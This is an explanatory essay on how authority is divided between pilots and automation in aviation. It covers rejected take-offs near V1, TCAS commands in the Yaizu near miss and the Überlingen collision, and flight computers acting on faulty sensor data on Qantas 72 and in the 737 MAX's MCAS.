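1. **How likely is the alarm to be right?** Let π be the chance that an engine fails during a take-off run, *a* the chance that the alarm detects a failure, and *b* the chance of a false alarm in a run without one. The chance that an alarm is real is *p* = π*a* / (π*a* + (1 − π)*b*). Suppose an engine fails in one take-off in 100,000 and the alarm always detects it. If there is also one false alarm in every 400,000 take-offs, then 400,000 take-offs bring four real alarms and one false one, so *p* is 80%.
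2. **What does each mistake cost?** A correct decision made in time counts as no loss. Let *N* be the loss from a needless stop, *G* the loss from going ahead with a failed engine when the aircraft should have stopped, and *T* the loss from a stop that starts too late. In this example they are 5, 10 and 100.
3. **What if the computer decides?** Below V1, it stops the aircraft at every alarm. It is wrong only when the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*N*.
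4. **What if the pilot decides?** The pilot continues despite a real failure with probability *m*, stops in time for a false alarm with probability *w*, and hesitates and then stops too late with probability *r*. The expected loss is *pmG* + (1 − *p*)*wN* + *rT*.

The pilot does better than the computer if

*rT* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)*N* − *pmG*

The first term on the right is the benefit of recognising false alarms, and the second is the loss from dismissing real ones. The left side is the loss from hesitating, which the general override inequality leaves out. Suppose the pilot dismisses 5% of real alarms and stops in time for 40% of false ones.

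| Share of alarms that are real | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss with no late stops | Pilot's expected loss with 2% late stops | Rate of late stops at which the two are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.25% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.3% |

Far below V1, a pilot who hesitates can still stop in time, so the column with no late stops applies and the pilot does better than the computer. Near V1, hesitation can make the stop too late. If 80% of alarms are real, one late stop in 500 alarms is enough to cancel the pilot's advantage.

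A third option is to shift authority from the pilot to the computer as the aircraft speeds up. Suppose 80% of alarms are real, half of them come early in the run and half near V1, and 2% of the pilot's decisions near V1 end in late stops. The average loss is 1.8 if the pilot always decides, 1.0 if the computer always decides, and 0.9 if authority shifts.

Inagaki reaches a similar conclusion in his own analysis. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these, the choice depends on the situation. He describes this as a proof that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide, but the proof is about expected losses and depends on the probabilities and losses used to calculate them.

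The example keeps the losses constant so that only hesitation changes. In reality, a needless stop is less dangerous at low speed, and a pilot who wrongly continues may have time to correct the mistake.

Giving a computer authority near V1 also doesn't settle whether it should stop the aircraft or continue by default. Always continuing has an expected loss of *pG*, which is lower than that of always stopping if *G* is below (1 − *p*)*N*/*p*. If 80% of alarms are real, that limit is 1.25. *G* may well be that low in the last moments before V1, because the legal definition of V1 already allows for an engine that fails slightly earlier.

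### Why not just warn the pilot?

Inagaki and Sheridan compare warnings with automatic action for cars. When the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing, a warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger, detects that the driver is not responding, and then gets the driver to brake. The chance of success is the product of these three probabilities. Automatic braking removes the last factor, so it prevents more accidents whenever drivers might fail to respond to a warning. However, if the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, unnecessary braking is worse than an unnecessary warning because the car behind may hit the braking car.

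They also point out that a computer could make fewer false judgements by collecting data for longer, but this would leave the driver less time to act on a warning. The trade-off would be worse on a runway. If the pilot has one second to react, an extra half-second of checking uses up half of it. A computer that acts on its own needs much less time to respond, so it can check for longer.

A better display might let the pilot respond faster. The usual message, "Engine failure", means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot also has to check the aircraft's speed against V1. Inagaki argues that if pilots always keep the decision, they need a display that makes this check for them and shows either "Go" or "Abort". *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which these messages were more effective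 than an engine-failure caution.

An "Abort" message that is correct just below V1 is dangerous a second later, when the aircraft has passed V1. Inagaki and colleagues call this "time-fragility" and suggest that it may affect both trust in the automation and pilots' confidence in themselves. They proposed and tested an interface that shows how soon the advice will expire. This is sensible, although it gives the pilot one more thing to read.

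In his 2003 chapter, Inagaki reports that the improved display alone could not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority moved between the human and the computer, so there was still a case for shifting authority. A display can interpret an alarm for the pilot, but the pilot still has to see the message and act on it. The chapter gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an airline would lose by keeping the decision with the pilot. The invented figures in the table suggest that the difference in accuracy would also depend on how reliable the experimenters made the alarm.

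Pilots would also have to accept the arrangement. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied how people rated their trust in automation that can take over decisions under time pressure. The researchers considered such automation necessary for safety but thought it was not obvious that people would accept it.

### The principle that the pilot must stay in command

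In 1980, Wiener and Curry wrote in *Flight-Deck Automation* that the question was no longer whether a cockpit function could be automated, but whether it should be. The NASA researcher Charles Billings gave an influential answer in his work on human-centred automation, including the 1997 book *Aviation Automation*. He held that the human must remain the final authority.

As Inagaki (2008) summarises the reasoning in *Improvement of Safety Through Automation*, humans must be in command because they bear the final responsibility for safety. They must be involved to command effectively, and they need information to be involved. Designers should automate a function only for a good reason. Operators must be able to monitor the automation and predict what it will do. The automation must be able to monitor the operators, and each must have information about the other's intent.

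The strongest reason for the principle is that aircraft sometimes fail in ways nobody has seen before. The pilot then has no procedure to follow and has to use everything they know to land safely. A machine that blocked the pilot's actions could remove the only chance of survival.

Inagaki replies that people have limited abilities and sometimes have too little time to use them. A pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still act too late. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame operators who had almost no time to respond just because they formally had all the authority. Inagaki also notes that under explicit allocation, the people who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. In a laboratory study he describes, Harris and colleagues (1994) likewise found that when workload could rise suddenly, automation that people had to switch on themselves might be less useful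 than automation the computer switched on.

A tension within human-centred automation also supports Inagaki's argument. A computer that must monitor the pilot may detect that the pilot is failing to respond. But if the pilot must always have the final say, the computer can only issue another warning.

A captain could partly resolve this by deciding before the take-off run, when there is time to think. The captain could arm a system that stops the aircraft for certain alarms in the last few seconds before V1, or leave it off because of a known sensor fault. The computer would then apply a rule that the captain controlled, which seems compatible with much of Billings's reasoning. However, this would not help if something happened that the rule did not cover.

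It would also have to be clear whether the captain could override the computer once it had started to stop the aircraft. Overriding it near V1 could be worse than either stopping or continuing, because the aircraft would have lost speed and used up runway. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes a 1994 accident in which a pilot and an autopilot worked against each other. The pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to descend without properly cancelling the command. The pilot pushed the nose down while the autopilot pushed it up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. It would be safer to let the captain contest the computer's authority before the take-off run than during the last second.

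### What a take-off computer might get wrong

Engine failures are so rare that even with a very good alarm system, most alarms could be false. In the example, there was one false alarm in 400,000 take-offs, and 80% of alarms were real. With one in 25,000, only 20% would be real, and the pilot would do slightly better than the computer even with 2% late stops. An airline would need good evidence about the rate of false alarms before letting a computer stop an aircraft, and collecting it would take a very large number of flights.

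The computer would also need to handle problems other than engine failure. OPSGROUP's *Go No Go Why Are We Rejecting Above V1* reports that engine problems have caused fewer than a quarter of high-speed rejected take-offs. Other causes include burst tyres, bird strikes, vibration, steering problems and warnings that the aircraft is wrongly configured for take-off. Inagaki notes that some of these can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. A computer that reacted only to engine alarms would leave most decisions about stopping to the crew, and might mistake another problem for a failed engine.

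But pilots also find these cases difficult. OPSGROUP describes a common policy of stopping at high speed only for an engine failure, a fire, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or an unsafe condition. Crews have trouble recognising an unsafe condition, and may stop above V1 for a burst tyre when continuing would be safer. OPSGROUP's example is a Learjet that ran off the runway at Columbia, South Carolina, in 2008. Evidence that a computer would sometimes misjudge an unusual event therefore has to be compared with how often pilots misjudge the same event.

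The V1 rule does not suit every event. It assumes that the aircraft can continue after losing one engine. *Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off* examines how eight experienced airline pilots would handle the loss of both. If a twin-engine aircraft loses both engines just after V1, continuing may be impossible, and stopping may be better even if the aircraft runs off the runway. A computer that prevented every stop above V1 would make the situation worse. The designer could add an exception for this case, but Inagaki acknowledges that designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime.

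These objections limit Inagaki's argument but do not defeat it. If its alarm is reliable enough, a computer may reasonably make the final decision about a well-understood failure in the last second before V1, which is much narrower than authority over the whole take-off. Pilots would still need the kind of simulator practice that Bainbridge recommends, to stay ready for cases the computer could not handle.

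The law would also need attention, because the US definition of V1 refers to an action that the pilot must take, and a computer taking that action would not easily fit this wording. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports that Pritchett, who studies how people and automation work together, sees a gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation regulations.

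Inagaki's 2008 article describes three competing theories of negligence. Under the first, a person is at fault if they failed to foresee an accident because they were inattentive. Under the second, a person is not at fault if they met their duty to prevent the accident, even if it was foreseeable. Under the third and strictest, a person can be at fault for not acting on even a vague fear that something might go wrong.

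If a captain correctly arms an approved system and it stops the aircraft because of a false alarm, the second theory would probably protect the captain. The third might not, if the captain had heard that the alarm was unreliable. Inagaki also observes that complex automation makes problems harder to notice and diagnose, which makes accidents harder to foresee. Reducing the captain's authority without changing the legal standard could therefore leave the captain liable for a stop they had no time to prevent.

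### What aircraft do now

In current practice, the crew decides whether to stop. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* explains that the risk of stopping increases as the aircraft approaches V1. Airlines usually tell crews to stop at high speed only for a major malfunction, such as an engine failure or fire, or at the discretion of the pilot in command.

Computers already influence the decision by controlling what the crew knows. Inagaki's 2003 chapter describes aircraft that delay the fire bell and the main warning lights during take-off, for example until the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The delay prevents an alarm from provoking a dangerous late stop, but for a short time the crew cannot respond to a fire that the sensors have detected unless they notice it some other way. The pilot formally keeps the final say, but decides without information that the designer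 chose to delay.

Other systems act automatically without deciding whether to stop. On the Boeing 777, losing one engine during the take-off run can turn the aircraft so strongly that the pilot struggles to control it. Inagaki reports that the aircraft automatically moves the rudder when the difference in thrust between the engines exceeds about 10% of an engine's rated thrust. The rudder movement helps keep the aircraft on the runway.

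A display can also help the crew without taking authority from them. Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Test of Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Indicates Successful Use* (1994) describes a computer display that NASA tested on a research aircraft. The display helped pilots monitor the take-off and decide whether to continue.

In some combat aircraft, if a crash into the ground is imminent, the computer tells the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki uses this system as an example of justified automatic action. This takeover is easier to defend than an automatic stop near V1 because the pilot has a chance to act first. On the runway, there may be no time to wait for the pilot to respond.

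In December 2019, an Airbus test aircraft took off automatically at Toulouse, using cameras to follow the runway while two pilots monitored it. Flying a normal take-off is a different task from deciding what to do when one goes wrong, so the test provides little evidence about who should make that decision.

Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, has more authority. It can land a small aircraft if a passenger presses a button or if it detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses an airport, flies there and stops on the runway, and a pilot who recovers can switch it off. Autoland takes over when there may be nobody aboard who can fly, whereas a computer that stopped an airliner near V1 would take the decision from two qualified pilots.

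## Collision avoidance: a computer that assigns climb and descent

Avoiding a mid-air collision, unlike rejecting a take-off, usually involves two aircraft. If both climb or both descend, they may still collide. Airliners therefore carry a computer called TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which assigns one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each crew controls only its own aircraft, and the command it receives makes sense only if the other crew obeys too.

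### How two computers settle on opposite directions

BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau, had to explain TCAS in detail after two aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen in 2002. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), it works independently of air traffic control, in these steps:

1. TCAS sends out a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically with their altitude. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
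2. Every second, the computer estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest. This is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed.
3. Above 20,000 feet, if the aircraft will pass too close and less than 48 seconds remain, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
4. At 35 seconds, the crew hears a command such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". Its official name is a resolution advisory.

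The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots. The warning came when they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, about 50 seconds before the collision, and the command came when they were 7.11 nautical miles apart, about 36 seconds before it.

The two units coordinate by radio so that their commands are complementary. They avoid making the aircraft cross each other's altitude, so the higher one normally climbs. At Überlingen, an altitude difference of about 50 feet determined which aircraft was told to climb. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its command.

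A crew should start to respond within 5 seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height and have 30 seconds left after the crews react. At that speed, each moves 750 feet vertically, ignoring the few seconds needed to reach it.

| What the two crews do | Vertical distance when they pass |
| --- | --- |
| Both obey | 1,500 feet |
| One obeys, the other stays level | 750 feet |
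| One obeys, the other does the opposite | 0 feet |
| Both do the opposite | 1,500 feet |

A crew that stays level when commanded to climb or descend loses half of the separation, and a crew that does the opposite of its command loses all of it, unless the other crew also does the opposite.

In most aircraft the pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. The command takes effect only if they act on it, so technically it is a suggestion. Until two accidents forced regulators to decide, it was unclear whether pilots had to obey it.

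### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet near the city of Yaizu, and a Boeing 747 of the same airline was climbing across its path. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, the controller noticed the conflict when the aircraft were about 10 miles apart and told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. At the same time, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

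Aviation Safety Network reports that Japanese investigators found the controller had used the wrong flight number, so he had probably meant to instruct the DC-10. With the right number, his instruction would have matched the TCAS commands.

The DC-10 crew obeyed TCAS and the 747 crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. After 15 seconds, TCAS commanded the DC-10 to descend faster, and its crew extended the speed brakes. After 31 seconds, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb faster, but the 747 kept descending. The aircraft passed each other 36 seconds after the first commands. ACAS II Bulletin estimates the vertical distance between them at 130 feet, while Fullbrook (2002) reports that they came within 10 metres. The violent last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747.

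The 747 captain's decision seemed reasonable from the cockpit. He could see the DC-10's contrail, judged that descending would resolve the conflict, and believed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account. But the investigators found that pilots at high speed and altitude can hardly judge another aircraft's motion by eye until it is very close. If the 747 had obeyed TCAS, it would have reached about 37,800 feet, 800 feet above the DC-10 even if the DC-10 had never descended.

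At the last moment, the DC-10 pilots pulled up and the 747 crew descended more steeply. Both crews were now doing the opposite of what TCAS had commanded (last row of the table), and this prevented the collision. Disobeying TCAS helped to save 677 people, which is some evidence against a rule of absolute obedience. But the DC-10 captain was acting on information he had lacked half a minute earlier, because he could now see the top of the 747 and judged that it was descending faster.

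In June 2001, Japanese investigators asked the government to study how pilots react to collision warnings, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). They later asked for international rules to rank the computer's commands above the controller's. The Überlingen collision had already happened by the time Fullbrook reported this request.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A Tupolev 154M with 69 people on board was flying west at the same height. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German report's appendices, which open with a *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, list the events to the second.

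| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev starts down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb command, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
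| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is on their right, when it is on their left |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

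All 71 people died.

The Zurich controller was covering two workstations because his colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. He was also guiding a late Airbus to another airport. The visual conflict alert and the main telephone system were unavailable because of maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

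The controller noticed the conflict about a minute too late to keep the required separation. He then gave an instruction that could still have prevented a collision, and turned back to the Airbus when he saw the Tupolev descending. He had no display of TCAS commands. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and 20 seconds before the collision it still showed the Boeing within 100 feet of its original height. He did not hear the Boeing crew's report, partly because the Airbus was calling on another frequency.

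The Boeing's copilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory. The captain began to descend within about two seconds of the command. He could not report the descent at first because the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency.

The Tupolev crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and could see its lights, but in the dark they could not tell whether it was climbing or descending. They had passed a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the main role in avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command.

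The copilot who twice drew attention to the climb command was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official function on the flight. The BFU thinks he probably understood TCAS well, but he was not assertive enough to make the captain reconsider and had no authority to correct the mistake himself.

### Two good plans and one collision

Either the controller's plan or the computers' plan would have worked by itself. Under the controller's plan, the Boeing at 36,000 feet would have passed 1,000 feet above the Tupolev at 35,000. In a statement published with the German report, Switzerland noted that simulations showed a safe vertical separation if both crews had followed the computers' first commands accurately. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller's plan and the other followed the computers'.

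A crew judging whether its own manoeuvre is sensible therefore also has to consider what the other crew will do. Suppose the aircraft are at the same height and the other crew obeys TCAS 95% of the time. If the first crew does the opposite of what TCAS commands instead of obeying, the chance that both aircraft move in the same direction rises from 5% to 95%. Doing the opposite is better only if the other crew is more likely to disobey than to obey.

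The Tupolev captain had good reason to think a collision was possible, because a controller had given him an urgent instruction and he could see another aircraft. Neither fact made the Boeing crew likely to disobey its computer. An instruction to the Boeing to climb would have changed that likelihood, but the controller gave none. The override inequality for laboratory operators includes the chance that a replacement command works. In a coordinated encounter, that chance depends on another crew, whom the pilot has no time to consult.

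The Russian Federation blamed the Tupolev crew less. In its statement, it argued that the Tupolev could not follow the climb command because the plane was already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above it. It also argued that the Boeing crew, on the same frequency, heard the instructions to the Tupolev and could have avoided the collision.

The first point explains why the crew did not change its mind later. However, the two aircraft were still at almost the same height at the first climb command, and the controller reported the traffic at 36,000 feet about 17 seconds after that. The second point is right that the Boeing captain could, in principle, have worked out what was happening. But if he had stopped descending and climbed just as the Tupolev crew decided to obey TCAS, both aircraft would have climbed. Expecting crews to work out each other's mistakes in 30 seconds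 brings back the problem that TCAS is meant to solve.

The BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew manoeuvred contrary to the TCAS command. It also blamed the staffing in Zurich and the incomplete, partly contradictory rules for TCAS.

### Who outranks whom

Before the collision, the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) said that nothing in them should prevent captains from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A warning against manoeuvring contrary to a TCAS command appeared elsewhere, in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller's instructions took priority.

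The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS. This claim is narrower than Inagaki's argument about take-offs. Pilots near V1 may not have time to use what they know, whereas pilots in a coordinated encounter lack crucial information about what the other crew is about to do.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands, whatever the controller said before, during or after them. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to *2001 Japan Airlines mid-air incident*. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, according to *ACAS II Bulletin*.

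Pilots may refuse a TCAS command if obeying it would clearly endanger the aircraft. For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority, and BFU also lists stall and windshear warnings. These exceptions make sense because the crew has information about its own aircraft that TCAS may not have used.

Seeing the other aircraft is no longer a sufficient reason to refuse a climb or descent command. The Boeing training manual in use in 2002 let crews deviate from the command if visual contact confirmed a safer course of action. The near miss over Japan shows why this was risky, because it happened even though both crews had excellent visibility and could see each other.

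Pilots may refuse a command that would be unsafe to follow, but BFU recommended that even then they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A crew told to climb that can't because of a stall warning should avoid descending if possible, since the other aircraft is probably below it and descending.

The rules shift responsibility along with authority. Under ICAO procedures already in force in 2002, once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions. Under American guidance from 2001, a crew that does not respond to a TCAS command effectively takes responsibility for the safety of the flight.

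This avoids the double bind of responsibility without authority, but only if the controller knows that TCAS has taken over. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew reported the TCAS command 23 seconds after it was issued, and the controller did not hear the report. BFU therefore asked ICAO to develop an automatic link that would send TCAS commands to controllers. The link would remove one source of contradictory instructions, but it could not have prevented the controller's instruction at Überlingen, which began 7 seconds before the TCAS command.

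### When one crew does not comply

A clear rule doesn't guarantee that crews will obey. The Tupolev crew kept descending although their manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command. A pilot may also see the other aircraft and decide that there is a better way to avoid it, as the 747 captain did over Japan. Designers therefore cannot assume that crews will always comply, although two accidents are too few to show how often they disobey.

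TCAS can reverse both commands when a pilot disobeys. Version 6.04a, which both aircraft carried over Japan, could not do this in such an encounter. Version 7, which both aircraft carried at Überlingen, could, but only if at least 9 seconds had passed since the first command and at least 4 seconds remained. The predicted separation also had to be greater in the new directions than in the old ones, and more than 100 feet. Finally, the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction.

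The last condition was meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would make crews trust TCAS less. But the Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same rate and stayed close in height, so the conditions were never met. The Boeing crew, who had obeyed, received a command to descend faster.

Version 7.1, now mandatory in Europe, can reverse commands in such cases. It checks whether an aircraft is moving as commanded and whether the two aircraft are still converging. If one crew is not complying, TCAS can reverse the command to the crew that is obeying and tell the other crew to continue in the direction it has already chosen. At Überlingen, it would have accepted the Tupolev crew's override, telling the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb.

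A reversal has to come early to create much vertical separation. Suppose both aircraft are descending side by side at 1,500 feet per minute. The obedient pilot takes 2.5 seconds to react to the reversal, then accelerates upward at a quarter of g until climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. This produces about 470 feet of separation if the reversal comes with 15 seconds left, but only about 120 feet if it comes with 8 seconds left.

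The computer also has to detect what the disobedient crew is doing. Six seconds after the climb command, the Tupolev pilot briefly pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped steepening. He then pushed forward again. From the aircraft's movement alone, a computer could have misclassified this as the start of a late climb. If a crew does start to obey just as the commands reverse, both aircraft will again move in the same direction unless that crew also obeys the new command.

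### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

In 2009, Airbus introduced an autopilot on the A380 that can fly TCAS commands itself. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot at any time. The aircraft now follows the command unless the pilots intervene, so a crew that is startled or slow no longer disobeys by accident.

Airbus's system would do less about deliberate disobedience. The Tupolev crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second as TCAS issued the climb command, because they were already following the controller. With the autopilot off, the system can only show the pilots how to fly the manoeuvre. To prevent a collision like Überlingen, it would have to take control from pilots flying by hand, and the manufacturer would have to show that it would never do so close to a stall or the ground.

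A newer family of systems, ACAS X, changes how the computer selects its commands. TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead built a probability model of how encounters develop and had a computer work out the best command for each situation in advance. In simplified form, the expected cost of a situation *x* is

*J*(*x*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*x*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) *J*(*x*′)]

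Here *a* is a possible command, including no command at all, and *C* is its immediate cost. *P* is the probability that the situation will be *x*′ a moment later. A near collision has a very high cost, while an alert or a reversal has a small one. The computer therefore reverses a command if the expected reduction in risk outweighs the cost of the disruption, without a separate rule such as version 7's 100-foot condition.

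The engineers can also model the chance that a pilot responds late or not at all. This makes the system more tolerant of human behaviour, but the result depends on how well the model describes real pilots. If the engineers overestimate compliance, the system may wait too long before reversing a command. If they underestimate it, the system may reverse a command just as a slow crew is starting to comply.

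ACAS X changes little for airline pilots, who still receive climb and descent commands and are expected to follow them. A version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also command turns, and the aircraft can carry out its commands automatically. But if such an aircraft meets an airliner, the plan for avoiding a collision still depends on the airliner's crew following the command it receives.

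## Flight computers with faulty sensor data

Some flight computers move an aircraft's control surfaces themselves while the pilots supervise. If a sensor is wrong, the pilots may have to stop a computer that is already manoeuvring the aircraft. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, computers pushed the nose down and the captain's controls had no effect for about two seconds, but everyone survived. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, although the pilots could counter the computer and had switches to disconnect it.

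### Envelope protection on the Airbus A330

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which an aircraft can fly safely. One of its most important limits is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing rapidly loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Lowering the nose reduces the angle.

On the Airbus A330 that flew as Qantas 72, the pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on the accident, describes three sets of rules, or "laws", for these computers. In normal law, they provide envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within limits on angle of attack, load, pitch, bank and speed, whatever the pilot does with the sidestick. After certain faults, the computers change to alternate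 law, which lacks some of these protections. Direct law has none, and the control surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's inputs.

### A gap in the checks

The A330 has three air-data units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. For most measurements, the flight computers use the middle of the three values, so one faulty unit can do little harm. Angle of attack was an exception because two of the sensors are close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The computers therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, and protected it with several checks:

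1. They compared the three values 25 times a second.
2. If value 1 or 2 was too far from the middle value, they ignored both for 1.2 seconds and used the last good result.
3. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted one new average without repeating the comparison in step 2 or limiting how fast the result could change.

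A single short spike in the data did no harm. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, step 4 let it through. On flight 72, the true angle was about 2.3° and the second spike was 50.6°, which gave an average of about 26°. When the spike ended, the limit on the rate of change, a safeguard against bad data, applied again and made the false result fall only gradually.

Two protective functions responded to the apparent danger of a stall. Together they moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, 10° in the nose-down direction. A larger error would have caused a milder dive. A spike of about 58° would have raised the average above 30°, and the computers would then have changed to alternate law and lost one of the two functions.

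The ATSB traces the gap to 1991 and 1992, when Airbus redesigned these checks to fix a problem found in flight tests. Reviews, safety assessments and simulations all failed to reveal the gap, partly because neither Airbus nor the maker of the air-data unit had seen a unit produce repeated spikes.

### Two dives over the Indian Ocean

Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when air-data unit 1 started sending data with false spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and false stall and overspeed warnings began to sound. Two minutes later, the nose suddenly dropped to 8.4° below the horizon.

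The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick. This had no effect for about 1.8 seconds, because the protective functions overrode the sidestick while the calculated angle was above their threshold. The aircraft lost about 150 feet before it responded normally, and 690 feet in all before it began to climb back. Less than three minutes after the first dive, it dived again, more gently, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

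At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The first dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened.

The backup computers did not prevent the second dive. Each flight computer has two channels that check each other. The channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and disagreed, so another computer took over, but it applied the same flawed checks to the same data. The computers did not record enough faults to change to alternate law until after the second dive. That change removed the stall protection for the rest of the flight.

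The ATSB considers it very unlikely that the gap could have caused the loss of an aircraft. One function works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. Below 500 feet, the other waits two seconds before acting, by which time the computers would have rejected the faulty unit. When Airbus simulated a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet.

### One switch and three crews

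The pilots could have stopped the computers from using the bad data by switching off the air-data part of unit 1. The ATSB found that this was the only thing they could have done to prevent the first dive, but that nobody could reasonably have expected them to do it in two minutes. The display showed a fault in the part of the unit that measures the aircraft's motion, but none in the air-data part. Messages also kept scrolling past faster than the crew could deal with them.

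So the crew contested the wrong equipment. They reset one of the flight computers, following the instructions on the display, and later switched it off on the advice of maintenance staff. The captain also disconnected the second autopilot, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required, although that autopilot relied mainly on a working air-data unit.

The same fault occurred on two other Qantas flights. In September 2006, on the same aircraft, the crew switched off the air-data part after 30 minutes, when they noticed a fault light coming on intermittently. In December 2008, on a different A330, the crew switched it off after 28 seconds. This second crew had a new procedure, which Airbus had first issued eight days after the accident.

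Three flights are too few to measure how much the procedure helped, and on the 2006 flight the fault lasted half an hour without causing a dive. But all three crews had the same switch, and the crew that had been told when to use it was far quicker. The procedure tells pilots to switch off the air-data part whenever the display reports a fault in the motion-sensing part, so they don't have to diagnose anything. They will sometimes switch off good air data, but this mistaken contest does little harm because two other units are still working.

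Airbus later redesigned the checks so that this type of accident could not happen again, and the maker of the air-data unit improved the unit's ability to detect such faults. The ATSB mentions several features that could have prevented the problem or reduced its effect, such as comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch.

### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled at high angles of attack. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing designed software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high.

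MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The original version used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5° in just over nine seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS could start again.

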